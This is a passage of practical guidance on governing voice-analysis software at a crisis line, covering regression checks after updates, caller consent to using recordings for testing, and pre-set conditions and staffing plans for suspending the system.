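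An update can cause trouble even if average accuracy stays the same. Suppose a new version corrects 40 of the old version's errors in 500 recordings but makes 40 new ones. Accuracy is unchanged, but reviewers who had learned where the old version failed will now be watching for the wrong mistakes. The service should look at the 80 recordings whose results changed, and repeat the pilot if they include serious cases. It should also keep the old version available until these checks are finished. The mix of clients can change without any update, such as when a new advertisement brings in younger callers, so the service has to keep taking random samples.

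People should be able to get help without agreeing to let the service use their recordings for testing. Someone in a crisis can't be expected to read a consent form, so the service can ask afterwards and delete the test copy if the caller refuses or doesn't reply. Callers who agree may differ from those who don't, so the service should report how many declined. Everyone recorded in a mediation or group chat needs the same choice. Where the law requires notice before software analyzes a voice, the service must give that notice first, even if it asks for consent to testing later.

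The service should write down the conditions for suspending the system before launch, when it has less money and reputation at stake. It should name the person who can suspend the system at any hour and specify how staff will work without it. On a crisis line, staff could answer people in order of arrival and still ask the opening questions. Staff need to practice this, because a service that can't operate without its software will be reluctant to switch it off. After a suspension, the line should contact people whom the error may have harmed, and restart the system only when the corrected version has passed the test it failed.
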